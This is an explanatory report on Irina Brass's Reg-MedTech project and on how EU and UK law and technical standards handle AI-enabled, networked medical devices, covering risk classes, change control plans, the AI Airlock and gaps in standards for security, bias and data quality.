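# Irina Brass on regulating connected and intelligent medical devices

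## The devices, the rules and Brass's research project

Medical devices are the instruments, implants, machines and computer programs that people use to diagnose, monitor or treat illness. Many now run on software, exchange data over a hospital network or the internet, and use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret readings or adjust treatment. Irina Brass, who studies regulation at University College London (UCL), has asked whether device law and the technical standards that support it are adequate for such products. She led her main project on the question, Reg-MedTech, from October 2021 to March 2023, with the research fellow Andrew Mkwashi and staff of the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body.

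### Which products count

The project uses the term "connected, intelligent medical device" (CIMD) for a medical device, including software that qualifies as one, that combines a network connection with AI. A UCL press release (2022) places these products at the intersection of AI and the "Internet of Medical Things", meaning medical equipment that sends, stores and processes data over networks. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, Straw, Brass and colleagues (2024) describe a practice case they gave to clinicians about a spinal cord stimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the spine. The stimulator used AI to adjust its settings to the patient's posture, and it would be a CIMD if it also had a link that sent its readings to the clinic. A pump that sends data to the ward's network but delivers a fixed dose is connected but not intelligent.

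CIMD is a research term. Device law does not set out manufacturers' duties under that term, so the older distinctions still matter.

Software inside a device, such as the control program of an intensive-care ventilator, controls a physical product and reaches the market as part of it. Software as a medical device (SaMD) serves a medical purpose by itself and runs on ordinary hardware such as a phone or a hospital computer. An app that analyses a user's data to help manage epilepsy would qualify if its maker intends it for that medical use. If the app uses AI, it is also AI as a medical device (AIaMD).

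The AI in any of these products may be locked or adaptive. A locked model applies the same rule until its maker updates it, while an adaptive model changes its rule as it learns in use. An implanted stimulator that changes its settings whenever the patient sits down may still run on a locked model, because a fixed rule can give different outputs for different postures.

Wellness apps, such as a step counter that suggests an earlier bedtime, fall outside device law because their makers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment. Straw and colleagues heard from people in the consumer implant trade, which sells radio chips that customers have implanted under their skin. Device regulation does not cover these chips either, even though they can cause infections and tissue injury.

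In practice, the border between medical devices and other health products is blurry, and so is some of the language about it. BSI's *Examining the regulatory and standardization challenges of connected and intelligent medical devices*, a case study of an earlier UCL project, gives smart wearables and wellness apps as examples of connected and intelligent medical devices, although many such products are not legally medical devices. A company whose product is legally a medical device needs a file of safety evidence and perhaps an outside examiner, while a company whose product isn't mostly answers to consumer and data protection law.

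### How a device reaches patients

The EU regulates medical devices under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and laboratory and home tests under a companion regulation. Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) uses the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which still rest largely on older EU directives, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The steps come in the same order in both systems and can be illustrated with an imagined app that reads data from a wristband and warns people with epilepsy that a seizure is likely.

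The company begins by stating the app's intended purpose, meaning the use for which it is offered. In the EU, software counts as a device when its maker intends it for a specific medical purpose, alone or in combination with other products, according to *Patient managed digital medical devices* (2024). An app offered to warn of seizures meets that test, while one offered to help users understand their sleep probably does not, even if the code is nearly identical. Regulators read the sales material as well as the label, so a bold claim on the website counts even if the claim on the box is modest. Standards add little at this stage beyond shared vocabulary, but they can cover products that the law leaves out. For example, the international specification ISO/TS 82304-2 sets quality criteria for health and wellness apps whether or not they are devices.

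A device's risk class depends on its intended purpose. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) lists the UK's classes for general devices as I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest risk. The EU uses the same four classes, and the United States has three. The manufacturer first classifies its own product under the legal rules, and the class can differ between markets because the EU's newer rule puts much software in a higher class than Britain's older ones do. No standard sets the legal class, but ISO 14971 describes how to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk and judge what remains. For the epilepsy app, the hazards would include a missed seizure, a false alarm that leads someone to take extra medication, and an attacker who switches the warnings off.

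The next step is conformity assessment, the check that the device meets the legal requirements. The company assembles technical documentation covering the design, the risk analysis, the test results, the clinical evidence and its quality system. For most Class I devices, the company checks conformity itself and signs a declaration. For higher classes, it must hire an outside organisation, known as a notified body in EU law and an approved body in British law. That organisation examines the documents and audits the company, but does not usually repeat the tests.

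Standards matter most at this step. The law sets general requirements, for instance that a manufacturer must develop software according to the state of the art and take account of information security. A standard translates these into procedures that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. BSI's *Using standards to demonstrate conformity* notes that the EU, the UK and the United States each keep lists of standards that support their regulatory requirements. In the EU and Great Britain, a manufacturer that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements which that standard covers. It may use another method, but then it has to persuade the examiner without that presumption. The main standards, besides ISO 14971, are ISO 13485 on quality management, IEC 62304 on the life cycle of device software and IEC 60601 on the safety of electrical equipment. *Challenges and Directions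 for Lifecycle Processes Supporting Conformity Assessment*, published by In Compliance, criticises these standards for focusing on conventional, self-contained devices and not explicitly addressing systems whose parts have to work together.

After a successful assessment, the company puts a mark on the product, CE in the EU, and sells it. Great Britain has its own mark, UKCA, but also accepts CE marks under transitional arrangements, so a British hospital may buy a device that no British organisation has examined. The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, published draft regulations on 8 May 2026 that, according to Hill Dickinson, could also open the British market to devices approved in the United States, Canada or Australia, subject to the MHRA's conditions. Standards make a mundane but useful contribution here, such as the common label symbols in ISO 15223-1.

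Post-market surveillance then continues for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer collects complaints, incident reports and performance data, and checks them for signs of problems. British duties include reviewing the data periodically and considering corrective action in the field when further serious incidents are possible, according to Brabners' *MHRA to change medical device post market surveillance requirements*. The MHRA proposed a stricter surveillance law in October 2024, and it took effect in June 2025. Taylor (2024), in *Euro Roundup*, reported it as the first major update to Britain's device framework. ISO 13485 adds procedures for handling complaints, and the technical report ISO/TR 20416 gives guidance on planning the surveillance. Software problems are often fixed with an update, and a significant update can mean that the product has to go through conformity assessment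 again.

### How Brass came to the subject

Brass came to medical devices from telecommunications. Her doctorate, at the London School of Economics, examined the role of standards-making organisations in radio spectrum policy for mobile networks. *Irina Brass*, a biography on a European University Institute site, describes her as Associate Professor in Regulation, Innovation and Public Policy in UCL's Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy. From 2017 to 2021 she chaired IoT/1, BSI's technical committee on the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection). In 2020 she joined the committee that advises BSI's board on standards policy and strategy. In the BSI case study, she complained that discussion of digital policy is too often about governments and technology giants, and that people misunderstand the part standards play.

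The case study is about a 2020 student project that was close to a pilot for Reg-MedTech. Brass suggested the topic and supervised five master's students, who spent eight months on it for BSI. According to BSI's slides, *Regulatory and Standardization Challenges for Connected and Intelligent Medical Devices*, the starting hypothesis was that standards might offer stability and predictability while new technology disrupted the established rules. The students reviewed the literature, looked for coming trends, interviewed 19 people from industry, universities and public authorities, and received 50 responses to an online survey about the difficulties device manufacturers face. They wrote a 191-page report.

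As the interviews went on, the students concluded that start-ups and small firms had no simple guidance on which rules and standards applied to them. They therefore also wrote an *Entrepreneurs' Guide*, which BSI had not originally commissioned, covering a device's life from concept to retirement. Two years later, Reg-MedTech reached a conclusion very similar to the students'.

### What Reg-MedTech did

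Reg-MedTech had public research funding through PETRAS, a UK research centre for the cybersecurity of connected systems. According to the record of its 2023 workshop report, *Emerging Digital Technologies in Patient Care*, the project examined how far existing regulation and standards address risks in cybersecurity, data governance and "algorithmic integrity" (roughly, whether the AI performs as it should). According to the project poster, PETRAS's *REG-MEDTECH*, Brass and Mkwashi also wanted to find the gaps in regulation and standards, work out what organisations need to keep software-based devices safe throughout their life, and explore new approaches such as more flexible regulatory pathways and liability spread across several parties.

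They first reviewed the literature. They then reviewed the standards in force or in development, and turned that review into a free online mapping tool. Next, they interviewed people with a stake in the field. Finally, on 27 April 2022, they held a roundtable with BSI and the MHRA on the problems that software poses for device regulation. *The Future of Medical Device Regulation and Standards* (Mkwashi and Brass, 2022), a 65-page white paper, presented the results that summer. A workshop with clinicians followed in February 2023.

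The poster gives these numbers of participants:

| Group | Interviews | Roundtable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government authorities | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Notified bodies and regulatory agencies | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Academic and research institutions | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Medical device manufacturers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Health facilities | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Industry associations and others | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Sum of the rows | 14 | 46 | 60 |

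The poster gives 45 for the roundtable, but this looks like a slip, because its rows add up to 46 and only 46 fits its total of 60. It is harder to explain why the poster lists no interviews with manufacturers when UCL's press release quotes a manufacturer and labels the source "interview-004". The team may have counted that person under industry associations and others, or the poster's breakdown may be wrong. The total of 60 counts "data sources", so anyone who both gave an interview and attended the roundtable may be counted twice.

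This was still a small consultation with experts. Hospitals and other health facilities supplied the largest group and manufacturers the smallest, at 3 of 60. The table has no row for patients, software developers or security specialists, although the poster names the last two among the people the team set out to interview. The small number of manufacturers matters most, because they have to turn legal requirements into a finished product. The 2020 survey may be better evidence of their difficulties.

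### The main claim

According to PETRAS's summary, Brass and Mkwashi's central conclusion was that regulatory frameworks for these devices' cybersecurity, AI and data problems were already emerging, but organisations lacked the standards and guidelines to help them implement those frameworks and comply. The weak point in the route to market is conformity assessment. A company may know that its AI has to be transparent but have no agreed way to show an examiner that it is.

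The claim is consistent with the law itself having problems. The poster's findings include unsettled questions about liability and risk classification, which no technical standard can answer. The manufacturer in interview 004 complained of overlapping authorities and thought that "having one regulation to rule them all will be very difficult". The poster's first finding, that standards-making lags behind innovation, also complicates the call for more standards, because new ones may arrive late too.

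The partnership with BSI may also involve a conflict of interest. BSI publishes around 2,500 standards a year and sells them, another part of the group works as a notified and approved body, and Brass had held BSI posts for years. A finding that standards are missing suits such a partnership. Criticism in In Compliance, which comes from outside the partnership, supports the finding, at least for devices that have to work together.

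"Emerging" also described two quite different situations. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation had applied since May 2021, so standards committees had a finished text to work from, which they lacked in Britain. *UK Regulatory Update* (Ordish, 2022) presented the MHRA's position in September 2022, the month of UCL's press release: the 2002 regulations still governed devices, and the future regime consisted of a consultation and a timeline. The MHRA published its draft of the main pre-market reforms in May 2026, more than three years after Reg-MedTech had ended. Anyone writing the missing British guidance in 2022 would have had to guess at much of the law it was meant to explain.

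## Risk classes for software that changes

Risk classification is one of the problems that technical standards cannot fix. Brass and Mkwashi wrote a 2022 conference paper on it, *Risk Assessment and Classification of Medical Device Software for the Internet of Medical Things*. In a white paper from the same year, they briefly explain that classification is difficult because security flaws and unpredictable learning can alter a device after its maker has classified it. How much this matters depends on what the classes measure and how much outside checking each one requires.

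### Rule 11 in the EU

Manufacturers classify their devices under Annex VIII of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *When is Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that software that drives a physical device or influences its use takes that device's class, while independent software is classified separately. A ventilator's control program therefore has the same class as the ventilator. Rule 11 is the main provision for independent software.

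| What the maker intends the software to do | Harm that could follow | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Give information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Give information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Give information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Anything less | IIa |
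| Monitor vital signs | Immediate danger to the patient if the signs change | IIb |
| Monitor other bodily processes | Not specified | IIa |
| Anything else | Not specified | I |

If more than one row fits a product, the strictest class applies.

The rows about decisions cover most medical software, because nearly all of it gives someone information that a doctor or patient usually acts on. In practice, most products are therefore at least Class IIa and need a notified body. EU guidance leaves a few products in Class I, such as an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive.

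The class also depends on how bad the harm could be, not on how often it happens. Two programs that inform the same decision belong in the same class even if one is wrong ten times as often as the other.

### Britain's older rules

Great Britain still classifies devices under rules taken from a 1993 EU directive, none of which is specific to diagnostic software. Standalone software counts as an "active" device, the category for powered equipment. An active device for diagnosis is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis" or monitors vital processes, and in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Software that none of the specific rules covers is in Class I.

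"Direct diagnosis" is open to interpretation. A company could say that its program diagnoses melanoma, or that it gives a dermatologist one more piece of information to weigh. With the second wording, the company can at least argue for Class I, sign its own declaration, register with the MHRA and start selling without an approved body having looked at its test results. In the EU the same product would probably be in Class III, because a missed melanoma can kill.

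Some quite sophisticated AI is in the lowest risk class. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, on a workshop held in February 2026, discusses TORTUS, a voice tool built on a large language model, which its maker had declared Class I. Other voice tools are not medical devices. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, recent MHRA guidance excludes some products whose makers intend them only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. This exclusion follows from the intended purpose, but a summary that leaves out a symptom can mislead a doctor whether or not the product counts as a device.

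### A classifier that gets worse

Suppose a program examines photographs of moles and tells a dermatologist which ones look like melanoma. In its maker's tests it catches 95% of melanomas, missing 50 in every 1,000. The model is locked, but two years later more hospitals have bought it, and their patients differ from those in the test data. For example, more of them have darker skin or come in with earlier and fainter tumours. The program now catches 90% of melanomas, missing 100 in every 1,000.

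The program now misses twice as many cancers, but its class is the same because the maker still offers it for the same use and the worst outcome of a wrong answer is still death. Nothing in Rule 11 or the British rules depends on the detection rate. The maker should update the risk analysis under ISO 14971, because harm has become more likely, and may have to correct the product, but neither step changes the program's class.

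Suppose the program still works as well as it did in testing, but the link that carries photographs from the clinic has a security flaw. An attacker uses it to alter 100 of the 1,000 melanoma images so that the moles look harmless. The program misses all 100. It catches 95% of the other 900 and misses 45, so it misses 145 in total. If the maker reruns its original tests, the program still scores 95%, because the model has not changed. The intended purpose hasn't changed either, so the risk class again stays the same.

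This supports Brass and Mkwashi's point that a device can change after classification, but it is weaker evidence that the classes themselves are wrong. A class determines how much checking a product gets before sale, and the severity of possible harm is a sensible guide to that. Reclassifying the melanoma program would achieve nothing in the EU, where it is probably in the top class already. The evidence behind the approval has gone out of date. The class matters much more if the program entered the British market as Class I, because in that case no outside examiner had checked even the original 95%.

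### Does Rule 11 put software too high?

Many manufacturers make the opposite complaint, that Rule 11 demands outside checks for software that could do little harm. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) singles out patients' self-management apps, most of which the rule has moved into a higher risk class. Review by a notified body takes time and money, and a small company may drop a useful product rather than pay.

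A comparison with the categories used by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, gives this complaint some support. The IMDRF sorts software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's output influences the decision, with Category IV the highest.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
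|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Three of the nine combinations are in the lowest category. Under Rule 11, software in any of the nine is at least Class IIa if someone uses its output to decide on diagnosis or treatment.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider bill that aims to simplify device law and has clauses on cybersecurity and the EU's AI Act. Commission official Al Khayat, as reported by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, said the new rule was meant to match the class more closely to clinical risk, avoid high classes where the effect on patients is limited, and align the EU with the IMDRF scheme. Al Khayat conceded that putting the IMDRF's grid into legal wording is hard.

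People disagree about whether the new wording would lower the classes. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for some software, and a product that dropped to Class I would no longer need a notified body. Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) treats a broader low-risk group only as a possibility. COCIR, the trade association for Europe's medical imaging and health IT industries, objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that several key terms are too open to interpretation. If so, two notified bodies could put the same app in different classes, and a cautious one could keep it in its current class.

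COCIR's objection seems the most important of these, because a company needs to know its class before it can plan tests or hire an examiner. The melanoma program would probably stay in a high class under any sensible version, since melanoma can be fatal. The change would mostly affect software for milder conditions.

The bill is not yet law, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed the procedure as still under way in March 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). Covington predicted that the bill would be revised and that no change would take effect until at least the end of 2026, so manufacturers should still be working to the existing Rule 11.

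### Agreeing on changes in advance

Putting the melanoma program in a lower or higher risk class would not help its maker repair it. The obvious repair is to retrain the model on photographs from the new hospitals, but the prospect of a new conformity assessment gives the maker a reason to leave the worse model in use for longer.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to remove that obstacle. The maker writes down the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and the regulator or examiner reviews the plan along with the original product. Later changes that stay within the plan can go ahead without another full review. The United States gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. Its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), expects a plan to describe the changes, give a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

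For the melanoma program, the plan might allow retraining on new photographs but no change to the intended purpose. The protocol might require the new version to catch at least 94% of melanomas overall, and at least 92% in every skin-tone group, in a test set that the developers have never used for training. It might also require that the new version raise no more false alarms than the old one. If the new version fails any of these requirements, the old one stays in use. If it passes, the maker releases it, tells the hospitals what has changed and watches the results. Offering the program directly to patients at home would fall outside the plan, so the maker would need a new assessment.

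A PCCP only partly addresses Brass and Mkwashi's two worries. It covers changes that the maker chooses to make, so post-market surveillance has to detect a drop in performance from 95% to 90%. It covers an attack even less, although it could speed up some repairs. A model that learns continuously may also change in ways that nobody can list beforehand. The plan would then have to set limits on the model's behaviour and require continued testing against them.

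The MHRA has examined such plans in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and the regulator work through difficult cases under supervision. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The technologies included tools for cancer diagnosis, rare eye diseases, obesity support and clinical note-taking.

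The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes a difficult test case, a tool that summarises text with a large language model. The team asked whether a PCCP could cover replacing the model with a newer version, such as Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6, or rewriting the tool's instructions to the model. These changes differ from retraining a melanoma classifier. The maker of a summarising tool often rents its language model from another company and cannot inspect how the new version differs from the old one, so it can only test the outputs. A new version might write better summaries on average but leave out drug allergies more often, so the tests in the plan would have to check for specific dangerous errors as well as average quality.

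The work used synthetic data and no patient data, so it is better evidence about how to write and monitor a plan than about whether one would make patients safer.

The MHRA reported on Phase 2 in June 2026, and one of its main recommendations was clear guidance on PCCPs. The result is modest, but it fits Reg-MedTech's central claim rather well. The MHRA had published joint principles for PCCPs with its American and Canadian counterparts in October 2023, yet almost three years later it found through its own test programme that manufacturers still needed clearer instructions. Phase 3, which opened for applications on 6 October 2026, will focus on post-market surveillance and the safe management of AI devices throughout their life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

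### The National Commission's proposals

The MHRA also set up a broader review, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which began work in September 2025 as an independent advisory body without statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people before publishing its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA hosted the Commission, and the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that the agency briefed its members on PCCPs, so the Commission's support for the agency's preferred tools is not wholly independent confirmation that they work.

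On classification, the Commission sided with those who think Britain checks too little. According to HTN's account of its report, manufacturers themselves classify many AI devices and programs as Class I, so regulators and hospitals know little about the risks and benefits. Some of these products may need more oversight than registration before anyone uses them. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that accounts for both clinical risk and the product's life cycle, with a light approach for products that really are low-risk.

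Britain and the EU are therefore moving towards each other. The Commission in London would subject more software to outside checks, while the European Commission would exempt some software from them. Both could be right, given how far apart their present rules are. The British government had already recognised the problem in 2022, when it said it would adopt a software rule modelled on the IMDRF scheme.

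The Commission makes a similar argument about change to Brass and Mkwashi's. It expects that checking every change before sale will become impractical as devices grow more adaptive. Models need regular maintenance to stay safe, and the Commission says the present framework "does not enable this best practice easily". It recommends that the MHRA create a clear way for makers to plan changes and have them authorised in advance, which is the purpose of a PCCP. It also proposes continuous monitoring of devices in use.

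Its most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Healthcare providers that can show they are ready would use a new model first, under close supervision and with extra safeguards. The maker would collect evidence from this use and receive fuller authorisation if the model performed well.

In the melanoma example, a small first stage limits the harm if the program performs worse than promised, but it also makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose the program catches only 90% of melanomas in practice instead of the promised 95%. It would miss about five more cancers than promised in a first stage that includes 100 melanomas, compared with 50 more in one that includes 1,000. But with only 100 melanomas, a program that truly catches 95% would still miss ten or more about 3% of the time by chance. If the hospital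 raised the alarm only at ten or more misses, it would detect the fall to 90% only slightly more than half the time.

Hospitals that qualify for the first stage will tend to have better equipment and more staff to catch errors, so good results there may not carry over to an overstretched clinic. The second stage would therefore need its own monitoring.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), which also sets out first steps for each. The government would still have to amend the device regulations to change any device's risk class.

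### How this compares with adaptive regulation

Before Reg-MedTech, Brass had worked on the problem of rules that change more slowly than the technology they govern. She and the political scientist Jesse Sowell applied ideas about adaptive governance to the security risks of connected products in *Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things* (2021). In adaptive regulation, rule-makers plan from the outset to collect evidence on how a rule is working and to revise it in response. The EU took the more usual approach with Rule 11, which it adopted in 2017 and proposed rewriting only at the end of 2025, after years of complaints.

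A PCCP is adaptive in a narrower sense, because the product changes under a fixed rule. Staged authorisation goes a little further, since the maker's permission to sell depends on new evidence. The AI Airlock is the closest match, because the MHRA uses it to find out where its guidance fails. However, the agency does not have to change a rule when a test goes badly.

The resemblance does not show that Brass influenced any of this. The MHRA's announcement of the Commission's report doesn't mention her, and by the early 2010s medicines regulators were already discussing "adaptive licensing", in which a drug goes to a limited group of patients first. The MHRA also regulates medicines, so it could have taken the idea of staged authorisation from there.

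## Gaps in standards for security, data and algorithms

The change plan for the melanoma program needed a pass mark, the share of melanomas that a retrained version must catch in every skin-tone group. A real manufacturer would have to choose that figure itself and persuade an examiner that it was high enough. The 2022 white paper by Mkwashi and Brass is largely about gaps like this, where the law sets a general duty but no standard turns it into a test that a product can pass or fail.

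UCL's press release on the paper lists seven challenges, five of them technical: managing security flaws, connecting new devices to old hospital systems, explaining what a model does, detecting bias in training data, and looking after data throughout a device's life. The release mentions recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and international organisations but does not list them, and the PETRAS project poster is no more specific about remedies.

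The project's mapping tool addresses the simpler problem that a small company may not know which standards already exist. It includes draft standards, which are useful to a firm whose product is years from sale because the final versions may be in force by then. But the tool can't supply a missing test, and it would need constant updating. *Regulatory round up April 2026* (2026), from the British health technology trade association ABHI, notes many new and draft standards on software, AI and other device topics.

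### Security flaws and old equipment

Suppose an infusion pump uses a free software library to handle network messages, and a researcher finds that a malformed message lets an outsider control the pump. If the pump's maker has no address for such reports, the researcher may give up. The hospital doesn't know that its pumps contain the library. Even after the maker writes a patch, a nurse can't restart a pump to install it while the pump is delivering a drug. Until someone installs the patch, an attacker could stop the pump or change the dose.

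A usable standard would require a public contact for reports, a list of every software component, a deadline for assessing each report, a test that each patch leaves dosing unchanged, and a date when support ends.

Some of this existed before the white paper. IEC 81001-5-1, published in December 2021, sets out how to develop and maintain health software securely, including how to handle reported flaws. In 2023, the American standard AAMI SW96 added requirements for managing security risk. The *AnMedPro* project page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI, unrelated to the British BSI) refers to "numerous norms, standards and guidelines" for connected medical devices. So the security gap was narrower than the phrase "currently missing" on the poster suggests. But these documents mostly describe processes. They require the maker to have a procedure for patches but let it decide how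 long a hospital may have to wait for one.

EU device law already refers to protection against unauthorised access, and the European Commission's bill of December 2025 would write more security requirements into it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), makers would have to design devices to minimise risks to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data, including risks from updates and network connections. They would have 30 days to report a severe security incident, or a flaw that attackers are exploiting, through the EU's device database. The reports would go to national incident response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

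Thirty days is a long time to wait for a report of a flaw that someone is already exploiting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which exempts medical devices, gives makers of other connected products 24 hours to send a first warning. In the pump example, attackers could spend weeks moving from one hospital to the next before the authorities heard from the maker. The bill would apply in Northern Ireland, as the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* confirms, but not in Great Britain.

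Old equipment is a harder problem. In February 2023, ransomware attackers hit Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States. They targeted medical imaging systems that ran outdated operating systems and were connected to several clinical networks, and the attack delayed patients' care, according to a policy brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Even a well-built new AI tool that reads scans shares this weakness, because it can't work if the scanner goes offline and will read altered images if an attacker changes the scans.

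Guidance from the IMDRF (2023) defines a legacy device as one that cannot reasonably be protected against current threats, whatever its age. Even a two-year-old monitor may therefore be a legacy device if its maker has gone bankrupt. A standard for connecting new devices to legacy devices would have to specify how the new device verifies which system it is connected to, how it responds when the data look wrong or the connection fails, and what the maker must tell the hospital about the network the device needs. IEC 80001-1, revised in 2021, already gives hospitals a process for managing the risks of connected devices.

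Hospitals may lack the means to follow security standards. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), based on interviews and working groups, recommends shared responsibility over a device's life, better vulnerability management, workforce development and mutual aid between organisations. It also suggests templates for hospitals with few resources. Templates are close to what Brass and Mkwashi asked for, but a hospital that has one network security specialist and can't afford a new scanner will gain little from another standard. For legacy equipment, the claim that the main gap is in standards looks weak.

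### Explanations, bias and data quality

The claim is stronger for AI. For example, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays may learn to give higher scores to images from the portable X-ray machine, because staff use that machine for the sickest patients. A patient with clear lungs who is X-rayed on it can then get a high score, and a doctor who sees only the score can't tell why. A heat map of the regions that supposedly influenced the score could make things worse if it highlights the lungs and leads the doctor to trust the score.

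According to the poster, specifications are needed on how to achieve transparency in practice and demonstrate it to an examiner. For the X-ray model, a standard might require the maker to mask the highlighted region and check that the score falls. It might also require a trial to test whether doctors catch more of the model's known mistakes with the explanation than without it. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes approaches to explaining AI systems in general, but it does not set a passing threshold that a notified body could apply to a medical device.

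Bias in training data causes harm when a model has seen too few patients of some kind. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, give the example of software that misses skin cancer on darker skin and so delays treatment. An average can hide this completely:

| Patients in the test | Melanomas | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
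| Lighter skin | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Darker skin | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A company could truthfully advertise 95%. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the problem but not measure it well. With only 50 cases, the true rate for darker skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. To estimate that rate to within five percentage points, the company would need roughly 280 melanomas from patients with darker skin. A usable standard would therefore have to specify which groups to report, how many cases each needs and how large a difference is acceptable.

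UCL quotes a manufacturer at the project's roundtable as saying that access to diverse clinical data was essential and "isn't captured in standards". The manufacturer also described companies struggling with algorithms that overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of their own dataset and do worse on other data. A standard that required diverse data would still not give a small company access to hospital records.

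Manufacturers have had more guidance since 2022. BS/AAMI 34971 (2023) explains how to apply the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers ways of treating unwanted bias. BSI's own main contribution is BS 30440, a 2023 framework for validating healthcare AI. It covers a product from the first idea through development and testing to monitoring in use. An auditor can check a product against the framework, and a hospital can make compliance a condition of purchase. This is useful even for Class I products, which reach the British market without outside review. But BS 30440 is a general framework, so the manufacturer of a melanoma program still has to justify its own detection rates.

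Data can also cause errors long after an algorithm is trained. British clinics usually measure blood glucose in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number 18 times as large. If a British meter sends a reading of 10, which is high, to an insulin app that uses American units, the app will treat it as dangerously low and may tell the patient to eat sugar, even though both products are working as designed.

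The white paper called for controls on data quality and integrity at every stage, from input and transfer to storage and analysis, and found that standards and regulatory guidance largely lacked them. For the insulin app, such controls would attach a unit, a time and a source to each reading, set limits for plausible values, and specify what the app does when a reading fails the check. Common formats for exchanging health data can already carry the unit, but the receiving app still has to check it. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which began to appear in 2024, covers data quality for machine learning across all industries, but leaves the maker to set the limits for a particular medical use.

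### The AI Act and its late standards

The EU's AI Act should eventually produce more specific standards on several of these points. Its duties for "high-risk" AI include data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an AI device is high-risk when device law requires outside assessment by a notified body. That covers the vast majority of AI devices but can exclude Class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves. If the proposed rewrite of Rule 11 moved an app into Class I, the app would therefore normally avoid both the notified body's assessment and the high-risk duties.

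For medical devices, these duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The stand-alone list also includes AI that triages emergency patients, so some health products may have to meet the earlier date. A device already on sale when the duties start will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, which gives makers a reason to avoid major changes to older models.

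The postponement is probably the best evidence for Brass and Mkwashi's claim, and it comes from outside their project. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*. The legislators gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the duties.

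The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The rest are still in development. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it perfectly and still not know whether catching 76% of melanomas on darker skin is good enough.

Preparations for notified bodies are late too. These bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can examine AI devices against it, and Team-NB, their European association, complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused and did not enable the national procedures for this. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law itself overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On that view, the postponement only gave companies more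 time, and better standards would help them comply with rules that are still too heavy.

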